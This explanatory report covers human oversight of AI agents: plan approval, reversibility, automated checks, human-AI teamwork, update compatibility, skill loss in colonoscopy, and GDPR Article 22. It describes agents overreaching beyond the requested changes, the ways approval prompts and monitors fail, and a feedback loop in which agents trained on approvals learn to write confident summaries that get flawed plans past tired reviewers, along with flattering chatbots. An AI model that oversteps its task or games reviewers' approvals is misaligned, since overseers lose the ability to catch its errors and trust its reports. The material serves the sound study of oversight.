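A user can approve a plan once instead of approving hundreds of steps. Users reject 39% of plans, so they evidently still pay attention to them. But a plan can't show every effect, and an agent may depart from it. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 51% of developers had stepped in because an agent changed more than they had asked for. Plan approval therefore works only if the software also limits the agent to what the plan needs, or pauses it when it goes further.

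#### Asking only about what can't be undone

Anthropic's February study estimated that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public programming interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, if only irreversible actions required approval, an agent that takes 500 actions would need approval for about four of them. An AI model judged each action from its context, so the estimate may miss some irreversible ones.

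*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes how software could sort an agent's actions. The software first blocks any action on a forbidden list, then allows low-risk actions, and asks a person about the rest. It sorts actions by whether someone could undo them and how much damage they could do.

Whether a command can be reversed can depend on the state of the files. Deleting a file is easy to reverse if the developer has saved a copy in version control, but may be impossible if she hasn't. The software therefore has to check the state of the files as well as the command. Auto mode now does this before commands that could discard unsaved work. Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts also tell the user whether she could undo an action, and how.

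#### Making more actions reversible

Designers can make more of an agent's actions reversible instead of asking users to approve more of them. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes in a separate staging area until the user accepts them. It also takes snapshots so that the agent can inspect the effects of each command and undo them. In eight of 11 test tasks with hidden destructive side effects, the agent found and reversed the damage by itself. In the other three, it took the changes to be part of the task, but the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as with the usual setup, and users had to step in less.

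Undo can't reverse sending an email or leaking a password, so software still has to control those actions beforehand. It also moves reviewing to the end, when the user may face a long list of changes and click "accept all" out of the same approval fatigue. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 55% of developers found large or multi-file changes difficult to review.

Yan suggests a compromise for reversible actions, a short countdown during which the user can cancel. The action goes ahead unless the user does so, which is level 6 on the ten-level scale, so the countdown protects only a user who is watching. Sandboxes, which limit the files and networks an agent can reach, also reduce approval prompts. Wang and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure of 84% fewer prompts in Claude Code. But an agent can still delete files inside the sandbox, and some legitimate work requires access to files or networks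 outside it.

#### Keeping a log

A log can't stop an action, but people can use it to find out what happened and tighten the rules, which is oversight from over the loop. Only 20% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues logged or audited what their agents did, although 58% of the practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues wanted lasting records of this kind. Practitioners also said they skipped long records of an agent's reasoning when they were tired or short of time. A useful log would start with deletions, messages sent and sensitive files opened, rather than list hundreds of steps in order.

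#### Leaving the gravest cases to people

Automated checks can also decide which actions a person sees. Suppose agents at a company take 10,000 actions, of which 20 are dangerous. If people had to approve every action and caught 13.6% of the dangerous ones, as Anthropic's testers did, they would stop about three. A check that misses 17% of dangerous actions and wrongly blocks 0.4% of safe ones would stop about 17 dangerous actions and 40 safe ones. If the check referred these actions to a person instead of blocking them, she would review 57 actions rather than 10,000, and about three in ten would be dangerous. She should be more alert than someone who has clicked through thousands of harmless requests.

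Yan's experiment gives reason not to rely on this. Seven of the ten actions that the AI model referred were overreach, and participants approved nearly half of those seven, no less than participants who had to review every action. In the company's case, a plain block would have stopped any of the 17 dangerous actions that she approved. The three that the check missed would never reach her.

Software can refuse the most harmful actions by default and make it inconvenient for the user to override the refusal. In Claude Code's auto mode, certain actions, such as sending code or passwords to an outside service, have no approve button, so the user has to leave auto mode or run the command herself. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user about each action. She then has to judge commands in a task where the agent has already been blocked repeatedly,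 and she may have had little recent practice.

Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Its experiment suggests that an ordinary permission prompt is a poor way to do this. A company could instead have the agent prepare the change on a copy of the system, describe its effects in plain language, and wait for an engineer who knows the system and has time to check the change.

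## How teams of people and AI work together

An engineer who approves an AI agent's finished change doesn't need to know how the agent works, as long as she can judge the result. But if she and the agent edit the same report all afternoon, she has to know which parts it is rewriting, which of its claims need checking, and what it will do with her corrections.

### What makes a group a team

Team members share a goal, have distinct roles and depend on one another's work. They also communicate in both directions, so any of them can ask a question or object. A spelling checker does none of this. It marks words without information about the document's purpose, and the writer can ignore it and still finish.

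An AI agent can be more like a team member, depending on how its designers set it up. For *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) built a workspace that prompted an AI agent every ten seconds to decide whether to act. The agent could send a message, rewrite text or change a picture without waiting for a request. A chatbot that answers only when someone types a question is more like a spelling checker, even if it runs on the same model.

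Ju and Aral also separate taskwork, the job itself, from teamwork, which includes planning, tracking progress, settling conflicts and keeping people motivated. An AI can be good at taskwork but contribute little to teamwork.

### Should anyone call AI a teammate?

Supporters of the word "teammate" point to what the AI contributes. Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Cybernetic Teammate* that generative AI can provide some of what people get from colleagues, including better results, knowledge from other fields and encouragement. According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), people supervise agents differently depending on whether they see them as tools, interns, service providers, teammates or experts. People give a tool a narrow task and check its output, but this is no longer enough when an agent acts more independently.

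Critics object that an AI can't answer for its work. *The Cybernetic Teammate* itself quotes a definition of a team that requires members to share responsibility for what they produce. An AI system can generate an apology, but it can't lose its job or pay compensation. *AI agents are not your “coworkers”* (2026), an article on the website of the International Society for Presence Research, says that calling AI an employee is a branding exercise that is especially convenient when something goes wrong. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy reports an interview with a manager whose organisation named its AI agent Kevin. When there is an error, people there ask why Kevin made it.

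Calling an AI an employee may also make people check its work less. Emma Wiles and her team gave 1,261 managers and executives 20 minutes to review up to five documents with planted errors, according to SUCCESS, a business magazine. The team told them the author was an AI tool, an AI employee called ALEX-3 or a human employee called Alex. HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* reports that the label made little difference to most of them. But roughly 23% worked in organisations that already listed AI agents on their organisation charts, and these managers detected about 16% fewer errors when the work supposedly came from an AI employee than when it came from an AI tool. They also relied more on other people's reviews and shifted accountability from themselves to the AI.

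This result comes from a fairly small subgroup. Only 813 responses counted as reliable, so if 23% of those also came from organisations that put AI on their charts, the subgroup had about 190 responses, or just over 60 for each label. The experiment also can't show that the charts caused the difference, since these organisations may differ from others in other ways. Managers checked most carefully when they thought a human had done the work, so the employee label did not simply make them treat the AI like a person.

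*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) argues the opposite, that people take more of the blame for a bad outcome when their partner is an AI. In its first study, participants imagined approving loans with either a colleague or an AI system, then rated their own responsibility from 0 to 100. The two ideas are compatible, because people may feel less responsible for what an "employee" does than for what a "system" does. Someone who accepts blame in an imagined case may also still check less carefully at work.

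Supporters and critics are partly answering different questions, because an organisation can plan its work around an agent that contributes as much as a colleague and still hold a named person responsible for the result. In the meantime, Wiles's findings are a reason to avoid giving agents job titles, since calling an agent a tool has no downside.

### Knowing what the others will do

In a good team, people often act without asking, because each has a picture of what the others know and will do next. A theatre nurse may hand over an instrument before the surgeon asks for it. When these pictures match, psychologists call them shared mental models. People build them by talking about goals, plans and progress.

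In a human-AI team, often only the person builds up knowledge of the other member. A doctor learns over months where a prediction tool is reliable, while the tool may have no information about what she knows or has already checked. What she has learned about the tool also goes out of date when the supplier changes it.

#### How a more accurate AI can make a team worse

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a tool that predicts whether patients will return to hospital after discharge. The tool is 95% accurate, and after a year the doctor has learned to trust it for elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients.

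Suppose the doctor sees 1,000 patients. The old tool made 50 errors, all on younger patients. She checked those cases and corrected 40 of the errors but missed 10. The new tool makes only 20 errors, but they are all on elderly patients, whose predictions she accepts without checking. She now accepts 20 wrong predictions, twice as many as before, even though the new tool makes fewer than half as many errors.

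Bansal and colleagues tested this in an online game. Paid workers sorted boxes into defective and not defective with help from an AI called Marvin, which was right 80% of the time. Accepting a right answer earned them 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost them 16. Workers could also have the box sorted perfectly without Marvin, but they earned nothing for it. Marvin made errors in a pattern, such as always getting blue squares wrong, and workers could learn the pattern because they saw the result after every box.

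A player who accepted everything would break even on average, while one who knew exactly where Marvin failed would accept only the other 80 of every 100 boxes and earn $3.20. If an update made Marvin 85% accurate but moved all its errors to boxes where it used to be right, that player's old rule would lead her to accept 65 right answers and 15 wrong ones, and she would earn 20 cents. If the remaining errors were all on boxes where Marvin already failed, she would still earn $3.20, and could earn $3.40 by learning where Marvin had improved.

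In the experiment, the update came halfway through 150 boxes and raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. Players did worse than they would have with the old version if the updated Marvin made new errors, and better if it didn't. Performance settled again once players had relearned the pattern. The doctor would probably take much longer, because she finds out whether a prediction was right only weeks later, if at all.

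#### Testing an update before installing it

Bansal and colleagues measure an update's compatibility as

compatibility = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version got right

Researchers trained pairs of models to predict reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital. The second model in each pair learned from more data and performed better overall, but it was right on only 40% to 76% of the cases the first model had got right. The first models had learned from just 200 examples, so an update to a mature product might change less.

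A high compatibility score can be misleading when a tool is accurate. In the worked example, the new tool gets 930 of the 950 cases that the old tool got right, so its compatibility is about 98%, even though all of its errors are new. A hospital should therefore also check which patients the new errors affect. It can run both versions on past cases before installing the update, then tell doctors that predictions for elderly patients need checking again.

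Developers can also train the new version to avoid new errors. Bansal and colleagues add an extra penalty for errors on cases the old version got right:

total penalty = ordinary penalty for errors + λ × penalty for errors on those cases

When λ is zero, the old version has no effect on training. Raising λ makes the update more compatible, with little loss of accuracy at low values and more at higher ones. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) tailored the penalty to individual users and got better trade-offs between compatibility and accuracy on average, though the benefit varied greatly between users.

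### Colleagues and AI at Procter & Gamble

The best-known field experiment on AI and teamwork took place at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble between May and July 2024. Dell'Acqua and colleagues randomly assigned 791 employees to work alone or in pairs for a day, with or without a chatbot based on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Participants worked remotely on real problems from their own business units, and the best proposals would go to the heads of those units. Expert evaluators scored the proposals without knowing who had used AI.

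| Who did the work | Quality, in standard deviations above one person without AI | Share of proposals in the top 10% | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 0 | 5.8% | 381 words |
| Two people | 0.24 | 9.5% | 412 words |
| One person with AI | 0.37 | 7.7% | 886 words |
| Two people with AI | 0.39 | 15.0% | 925 words |

One person with AI did at least as well as two people without it. The AI also helped people work outside their own field. Researchers working alone without AI tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff tended to propose commercial ones, but with AI the two groups' proposals were about equally technical. People who used AI also reported feeling more enthusiastic.

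A pair gained less from the AI than a lone worker did. Adding AI to a pair raised quality by about 0.15 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Pairs with AI produced the most top proposals, but their lead over pairs without AI was also not statistically significant. *The Cybernetic Teammate* tentatively attributes about 60% of the lone worker's gain to the AI filling the role of a colleague, because a pair already has a colleague's help and gained less.

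A simpler possible explanation is that the AI brought everyone to about the same level, whether or not they had a partner, since many participants kept more than three-quarters of its sentences in their final proposals. That would make the AI very useful, but a program can let one person do the work of two without being a colleague.

The evaluators may also have favored longer answers. The researchers found no link between length and quality among people who worked without AI, which is some evidence against this, but those proposals were mostly much shorter than the AI-assisted ones.

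In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, people without AI were better at judging their own ideas. Participants first wrote five ideas and chose one to develop. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about half the time, compared with about 37% for participants with AI and 20% for a random choice. The ideas chosen with AI were still better, because AI-assisted ideas were much better on average. The paper suggests that people judged better without AI because AI tends to agree with them, whereas colleagues argue. A company could test this by having staff generate ideas with AI and choose among them in a meeting without it.

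The experiment lasted one day and most partners hardly knew each other, so it is little evidence about teams that work together for years. It also used an AI that responded only when people asked it questions.

### Making advertisements with a person or an AI

In October 2024 Ju and Aral randomly paired 2,234 people with either another person or an AI agent based on GPT-4o. Each pair had 40 minutes to make as many advertisements as possible for a think tank's annual report. Partners could chat and edit the same text and images. The agent could do everything a person could, except submit the finished advertisement. Nobody told participants what kind of partner they had, but 94.5% of those with an AI worked it out.

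In one study, people working with AI submitted about 5.8 advertisements each, 50% more than the 3.9 per person in human pairs. Human pairs still submitted more per team, about 7.7, even though they were at a disadvantage because both partners had to confirm each submission. The study had no participants working alone, so it doesn't show how much the AI added.

Independent raters preferred the text from human-AI pairs and the images from human pairs. The human-AI texts were also more alike. Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the advertisements on the social network X, where users saw them nearly five million times. They found no significant overall difference between the two kinds of pairs in clicks, cost per click or how long people read the report. Advertisements with better text got slightly more clicks, and Ju and Aral estimate this advantage at about 1% for human-AI pairs.

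Having an AI partner changed how people worked more than it changed the results. People working with an AI sent 56% more messages and made 73% fewer edits to the text themselves than people in human pairs. More of their messages were instructions, suggestions and plans, and fewer were friendly or emotional. For example, a typical participant asked the AI for a picture of a professional at a desk, while people in human pairs also sent social messages, such as apologies for fetching coffee.

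Human pairs that exchanged more friendly talk produced more advertisements. Human-AI pairs that did so produced lower-quality ads, while those that sent more messages about the task produced higher-quality ones. People may do better to simply give an AI clear instructions, but Ju and Aral did not assign conversation styles, so people who were already good at using AI may have been both more direct and more successful.

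#### Matching the AI's personality to its partner

Prompts gave the AI agents in this experiment different personalities by randomly setting each one high or low on five traits that psychologists commonly measure: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Their human partners had filled in a short questionnaire on the same traits. Ju and Aral (2025), in *Personality pairing improves human–AI collaboration*, analysed the 1,258 people with AI partners and their 7,266 advertisements.

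Three combinations lowered quality the most:

| Person | AI | Effect on quality, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Extraverted | Conscientious | −0.39 |
| Conscientious | Agreeable | −0.29 |
| Neurotic | Conscientious | −0.26 |

Neither matching similar personalities nor combining opposites explains all the results. In the three worst combinations, the AI questioned its partner slightly less and followed instructions slightly more, which fits the idea that a team needs some disagreement. People may not notice when a combination works badly, because no combination significantly affected how they rated the teamwork.

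Organisations shouldn't assign AI personalities based on this evidence yet. Ju and Aral could not have predicted the bad combinations in advance, and their analysis reused the participants from the first one, so another experiment needs to confirm the pattern. The prompts also changed the agents' measured behaviour only slightly, by 0.12 to 0.17 standard deviations, which makes the larger effects on quality somewhat surprising.

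### Several people and several agents

These experiments had at most two people and one AI. Larger teams have more to coordinate. A team of three people has three pairs of members, and adding five AI agents raises that to 28. Most pairs may never need to exchange anything, but someone has to decide which ones do.

Adding a capable AI can make a team perform worse. *The Cybernetic Teammate* cites a laboratory study in which an AI was better at the task than people were, but team performance fell after it joined because trust and coordination suffered. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), a human expert secretly controlled the supposed AI. Teams with this fake AI still did worse than all-human teams, though the difference was not significant on easy tasks. A lack of skill is unlikely to explain these results. People may have coordinated less with a partner they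 thought was a machine, or the expert may have behaved differently in that role.

#### When everyone could check, and nobody does

People often do less when others could act instead, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) traces the idea to 1960s experiments on bystanders and to research on the Challenger space shuttle disaster, and studies it in teams of AI agents.

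A second reviewer can also be useless if each reviewer relaxes because the other is checking. Suppose one reviewer working alone catches 60% of an AI's errors. If their misses are independent, two such reviewers would together miss only 16% when both work as hard as they would alone. But if each relaxes and catches only 35%, together they would miss 42%, more than the single reviewer's 40%. Adding an AI checker can have the same effect if people start to leave the checking to it. The managers in Wiles's experiment who caught fewer errors and asked others for more help may have been doing something similar.

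#### Less talk and unclear handoffs

A person who can ask an AI may stop asking colleagues. This is tempting because, in the Procter & Gamble study, people working alone with AI got much of the breadth that a colleague from another department would have brought. But Ju and Aral point to research showing that friendly talk also helps people feel safe enough to admit errors and suggest untested ideas. Their own experiment measured messages between partners, so it can't show whether people in a larger team talk less to each other once agents join.

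Handoffs can fail when team members mean different things by the same word. Suppose one agent drafts a bid for a contract, another marks it "checked", and a manager sends it to the client. The second agent checked only that the totals added up, but the manager thinks it also compared the prices with the supplier's quotes, which nobody did. If the agents had been people, a casual conversation might have revealed the misunderstanding.

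### Which remedies have been tested

The most direct evidence for having a single decision-maker comes from teams made up only of AI agents. *Aligning AI Teams* and earlier work by Naumov and Tao both conclude that giving one agent authority over the outcome can prevent diffusion of responsibility, although they define the problem differently. This would probably work with a person too, if she knows the decision is hers and has the time and information to make it.

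The field experiments used such roles but did not test whether they help. At Procter & Gamble, one randomly chosen member of each pair took the lead, sharing the screen and submitting the proposal. Whether the lead came from research or the commercial side made no significant difference. But every pair had a lead, so the experiment had no pairs without one for comparison. Ju and Aral let only the human submit advertisements in human-AI pairs, and they did not compare this with letting the agent submit them itself.

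When an organisation assigns roles, it should ask the people who do the work. *AI agents are not your "coworkers"* describes a Stanford project in which researchers told 1,500 workers in 104 jobs what AI could do and asked them what would help. Law clerks liked the idea of AI tracking progress across cases. Sales representatives did not want AI to verify customers' credit ratings, although technical experts considered that task very suitable for it.

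The manager could name one employee to decide whether the contract bid goes out. Each agent would list in its handoff note what it had checked, what it had changed and what remained open, writing "totals added up, prices not compared with quotes" instead of just "checked". The manager could test the arrangement by planting a wrong price in a draft bid and seeing whether anyone stops it.

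## How using AI erodes the skill needed to oversee it

A wrong price planted in a draft bid shows whether staff can catch such an error today. It doesn't show whether they will still catch it after three years in which AI agents have written every bid. People may get worse at checking an AI the longer they use it, for any of three reasons:

| Loss | Example | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
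| A skill fades | A doctor who once recognised flat growths in the bowel no longer does | The same people do worse without AI than before, even when they try hard, and recover only with practice |
| A person never learns the skill | A trainee has only ever looked for growths with AI marks on the screen | People randomly assigned to train with AI do worse on their own than people who trained without it |
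| A habit of checking lapses | A doctor looks less thoroughly because she is used to AI alerts | Performance drops while people are used to AI, and recovers quickly after a warning, a reward or feedback |

Most studies measure only whether people perform worse without AI. Worse performance could mean that people have lost the skill or that they still have it but have stopped using it, and these problems need different remedies.

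### The Polish colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which she finds at least one, and patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. AI software can mark suspected growths on the screen during the examination.

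Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The study compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before the software was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%), a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

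Advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, stayed at about 6 per 100 examinations. But these are rare, and the confidence interval includes a rise or fall of about half.

#### Other explanations for the fall

The study had no comparison centres without AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the fall. For example, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. Diagnostic colonoscopies, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggests that the heavier workload may have left doctors tired or short of time.

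The total workload may have risen much less than these figures suggest, because the extra patients replaced screening patients. A change in the mix of patients is perhaps the more serious problem. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, and detection fell in every category of referral reason, but the reason was unknown for more than a third of patients.

Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations with AI, compared with 28.4% of those before the software was introduced. Randomised trials have found that AI raises detection by about 8 percentage points, so the rate should have gone up. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have become less thorough even when using AI.

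Chance may also explain part of the decline. The rate fell from 39.7% to about 28% at the centre where it was initially highest, but by less than one percentage point at the centre where it was lowest. A centre that happens to have an unusually good three months will tend to do worse in the next three, with or without AI.

If AI did cause the fall, a change in habit explains it better than a loss of skill. Osmani doubts that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and focused when working without AI. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy with AI, and another in which doctors detected less on mammograms when they expected AI support.

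### Later studies found no decline

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of clinical deskilling only in the Polish study. Two other studies measured detection without AI over longer periods and found no decline.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they gave it up. The outcome was the share of examinations in which they found a growth of at least 5 millimetres:

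| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before, but the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. The doctors also estimated the size of each growth by eye, and three of the inexperienced ones did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

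The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped completely. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear once people stop using AI. That would make sense if the doctors had fallen out of a habit, but the Norwegian trial can't show whether their performance fell and then recovered, because it didn't measure how they performed without AI during the months when they had it.

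A Japanese study had a setup more like the Polish one. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one hospital for three years after it put AI in half of its examination rooms, and doctors worked both with and without it. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of examinations before the hospital introduced AI got better at examinations without it, and the others stayed about the same.

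Three years of ordinary practice could have hidden some loss of skill. The patients may also have differed, since doctors found invasive cancer in 1.8% of those examined without AI and 0.7% of those examined with it. Henry and East pointed out this gap in cancer rates, and Okumura and colleagues attribute it mainly to unmeasured differences between patients in their *Reply to Henry and East*. They also say that studies of deskilling so far vary too much in design for a definite conclusion.

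The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls the Japanese result reassuring, but points out that the research team included developers of the AI system. It also misdescribes the Polish study as finding a decline after AI was withdrawn, especially among less experienced doctors. All the doctors in that study were experienced, and they still had AI.

### People who learn with AI

Trainees are a separate case, because they may have no earlier skill to fall back on. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three doctors in Kraków who had trained with AI and three who had trained without it. Over their first 1,000 independent examinations each, all without AI, the AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5% of patients and the others in 30.3%. Orzeszko and colleagues think frequent alerts had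 taught the AI-trained doctors to inspect the bowel more carefully. Those doctors also seemed to spend about a minute longer on each examination, though 38% of the times were missing.

This study is weaker than its 6,000 patients make it seem, because a comparison of training methods depends on the number of doctors, and there were only six. Even if every AI-trained doctor had outperformed every other doctor, that would happen by chance one time in 20, since there are only 20 ways to split six doctors into two groups of three. The doctors also weren't randomly assigned to their training. In the Norwegian trial, the inexperienced doctors found more while the AI was on but showed no clear lasting gain, so the AI may have helped them without teaching them much.

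*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports a randomised experiment outside medicine. In it, 354 people worked on fraction problems, 191 of them with an AI assistant that would give the answer on request. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone the same three problems to solve alone. People who had used AI did worse on these problems and skipped more of them. The researchers treated skipping as a measure of persistence because a wrong answer carried no penalty.

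One short session is unlikely to make anyone forget fractions. The participants who used AI may have had less practice just before the test, or they may have resented losing the assistant halfway through. The experiment shows that brief use of AI can reduce effort afterwards, but it doesn't show what happens to someone who learns a profession with AI.

### Does overseeing AI agents make people worse at it?

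Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". Because an AI agent does most of the work, its user gets less practice at the task and has less reason to think hard about it. She also has to approve a stream of steps that she can't properly follow, which leads to approval fatigue. She starts to rely on shortcuts, such as assuming the agent will follow its plan, and approves things she would once have questioned.

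Mitchell and colleagues then describe a possible feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train the agent on them, the agent may learn to produce whatever tired people approve.

Suppose an agent writes 100 plans, and 10 have a serious flaw. When it writes detailed plans, reviewers reject six flawed ones and four sound ones, so they approve 90. When it writes short, confident summaries of the same plans, reviewers reject only two flawed ones and one sound one, so they approve 97. Training on approvals would favour the summaries, even though reviewers approve eight flawed plans instead of four. This can happen without the agent intending to deceive anyone.

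The evidence for each step in the argument varies:

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| People pay less attention after many approvals | Direct but limited, from Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands |
| Overseers rely on shortcuts | Direct. Research on experienced developers describes them assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests |
| Long use of agents erodes the skill to judge their work | Mostly analogy, from older automation and from other uses of AI such as essay writing |
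| Careless approvals enter training | Plausible. Developers commonly train models on human feedback and often evaluate agents by how users respond |
| This training makes agents harder to oversee | Analogy with chatbots that flatter people, which users prefer and trust more |

The essay-writing research found weaker brain connectivity in people who used a language model. This doesn't show that they would miss more of an agent's mistakes. Researchers could test whether using AI erodes the skill needed to oversee it by randomly assigning developers to work with or without agents for several months, then having them all look for planted errors in the same code.

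Mitchell and colleagues call their loop "potential", which is fair. They note that developers increasingly train models on feedback from other AI systems, and see this as a reason not to rely on human feedback to correct the models. But the same trend weakens their loop, because a tired person's approvals matter less if an AI supplies the ratings. People's careless judgments could still have an effect if that AI had learned from them.

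A common objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent needs a person to authorise its actions while it is still working. They also think agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. This makes adaptation harder but doesn't rule it out, and the better doctors in the Japanese study did improve while working with AI.

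### When a skill can safely lapse

Losing a skill isn't always a problem. If a machine is reliable and there is another way to cope when it fails, people may do better to spend their time on something else. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) describes a study of more than 334,000 US colonoscopies. Detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at centres that received AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at centres that didn't. The gain of about 5 percentage points relative to centres without AI didn't depend on how long ago the doctors had qualified. A patient might reasonably care more about this gain than about how well her doctor would do without the software.

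Suppose a hospital does 10,000 colonoscopies a year and its AI is unavailable for 1% of them. If doctors' detection rate without AI has fallen by 6 percentage points, they will miss adenomas in about six more of those 100 patients. The hospital could avoid these extra misses by rebooking the patients for a day when the AI is working.

The argument fails if people need the same skill while the AI is working. Colonoscopy software can mark only growths that the camera shows, so doctors still have to steer the camera carefully around the folds of the bowel. If they become careless about this and detection with AI falls by one point, they will miss adenomas in about 99 more patients a year. Similarly, an engineer who approves an agent's changes needs to understand the system every time, not only when the agent fails.

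A fallback can also disappear without anyone noticing. A hospital may plan to rely on a neighbouring hospital's doctors if its AI fails, but those doctors may use the same software and lose it at the same time. The plan may also depend on older doctors who learned without AI and will retire. Calafiore describes an editorial's warning that AI could hide gaps in trainees' skills until the AI is taken away.

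### Ways to keep the skill

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers regularly do the underlying task without AI. The colonoscopy studies give only mixed support for this. The Polish doctors already alternated between days with and without AI, and their detection without it fell. The Japanese doctors also alternated, but their detection without it did not fall. Regular work without AI may therefore not be enough, at least if nobody checks how well people do it.

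Working without AI can also mean worse care for patients. If the hospital turned off its software for one in ten of its 10,000 colonoscopies a year, and the US gain of 5 points applied there, doctors would miss adenomas in about 50 more patients a year. It is better for the person to work alone first and then switch on the AI for the same case, as radiologists did with the AI marks in the Swedish breast-screening trial. This provides practice without denying any patient the AI's help, though in a colonoscopy it could mean inspecting the bowel twice.

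Simulators, which Bainbridge recommended for plant operators, avoid the risk to patients and customers. A software company could recreate a past accident on a copy of its system and have engineers find and repair the damage without an AI agent's help. This might preserve a fading skill, though it would do little for an engineer who knows how to check a change but doesn't bother.

Rotation is aimed more at attention. Staff can move between tasks, or between versions of one task with and without AI. Mitchell and colleagues point out that this has the advantage of not relying on tired people to notice that they are tired. But if every job in the rotation uses AI, nobody practises working without it.

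Recertification requires people to prove periodically that they can still do the task. Detection rates at work are a poor basis for this because they vary so much by chance. To have an 80% chance of identifying a fall in the detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4%, a hospital would need about 825 examinations before the fall and 825 after it. The Polish study had about 76 examinations per doctor in total.

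A test on recorded examinations with known growths would give an answer much sooner. With 200 growths, it would measure a doctor's catch rate to within about six percentage points. It would show whether she can recognise a growth, but not how carefully she steers the camera, and people try harder when they know they are being tested. If she passes but still misses growths that are visible in recordings of her ordinary work, she has probably lost the habit of looking carefully rather than the ability to recognise growths, and more training in recognising them is unlikely to help.

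Mitchell and colleagues present their measures as proposals and call for others to evaluate them. Budzyń and colleagues want randomised crossover trials, in which the same doctors work both with and without AI for a period each, in random order. Such a trial could also test a countermeasure by giving some of the doctors regular feedback on their detection rate without AI and measuring whether that rate declines less than the other doctors'.

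## What laws and sector rules require of the human

Legal rules on human oversight differ in what they require. Some require only that a person take part in the decision. Others require that person to have a licence, training or the authority to refuse. A few require someone to show that the oversight works. Airline pilots, for example, have to pass regular simulator checks to keep flying, but a loan officer who reviews an AI's credit decisions usually faces no such test, although she may lose her skill in the same way.

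### Decisions based "solely" on automated processing

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The automatic refusal of a loan is a typical case. An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it or if the person has explicitly consented. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person explain their side, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

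As worded, Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, points out that even nominal human involvement may be enough to avoid the restriction, which gives organisations a reason to have staff rubber-stamp the machine's decisions. European data protection authorities responded with guidance that oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture".

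#### When a score is itself the decision

A person at a lender can make the final decision on a loan but base it almost entirely on another company's score. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on such a case in December 2023. A lender had refused a loan to an applicant after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave the applicant a poor score. When the applicant asked how the score was calculated, SCHUFA gave only general information and treated the details as a trade secret. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision.

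In SCHUFA, the court held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the law would have a gap, because the lender would have to explain a decision without knowing how the score worked, while the agency that did know would have no duty to explain it. After this ruling, whether Article 22 applies depends on how much the score determines the outcome, so a signature on the refusal is not enough to avoid it.

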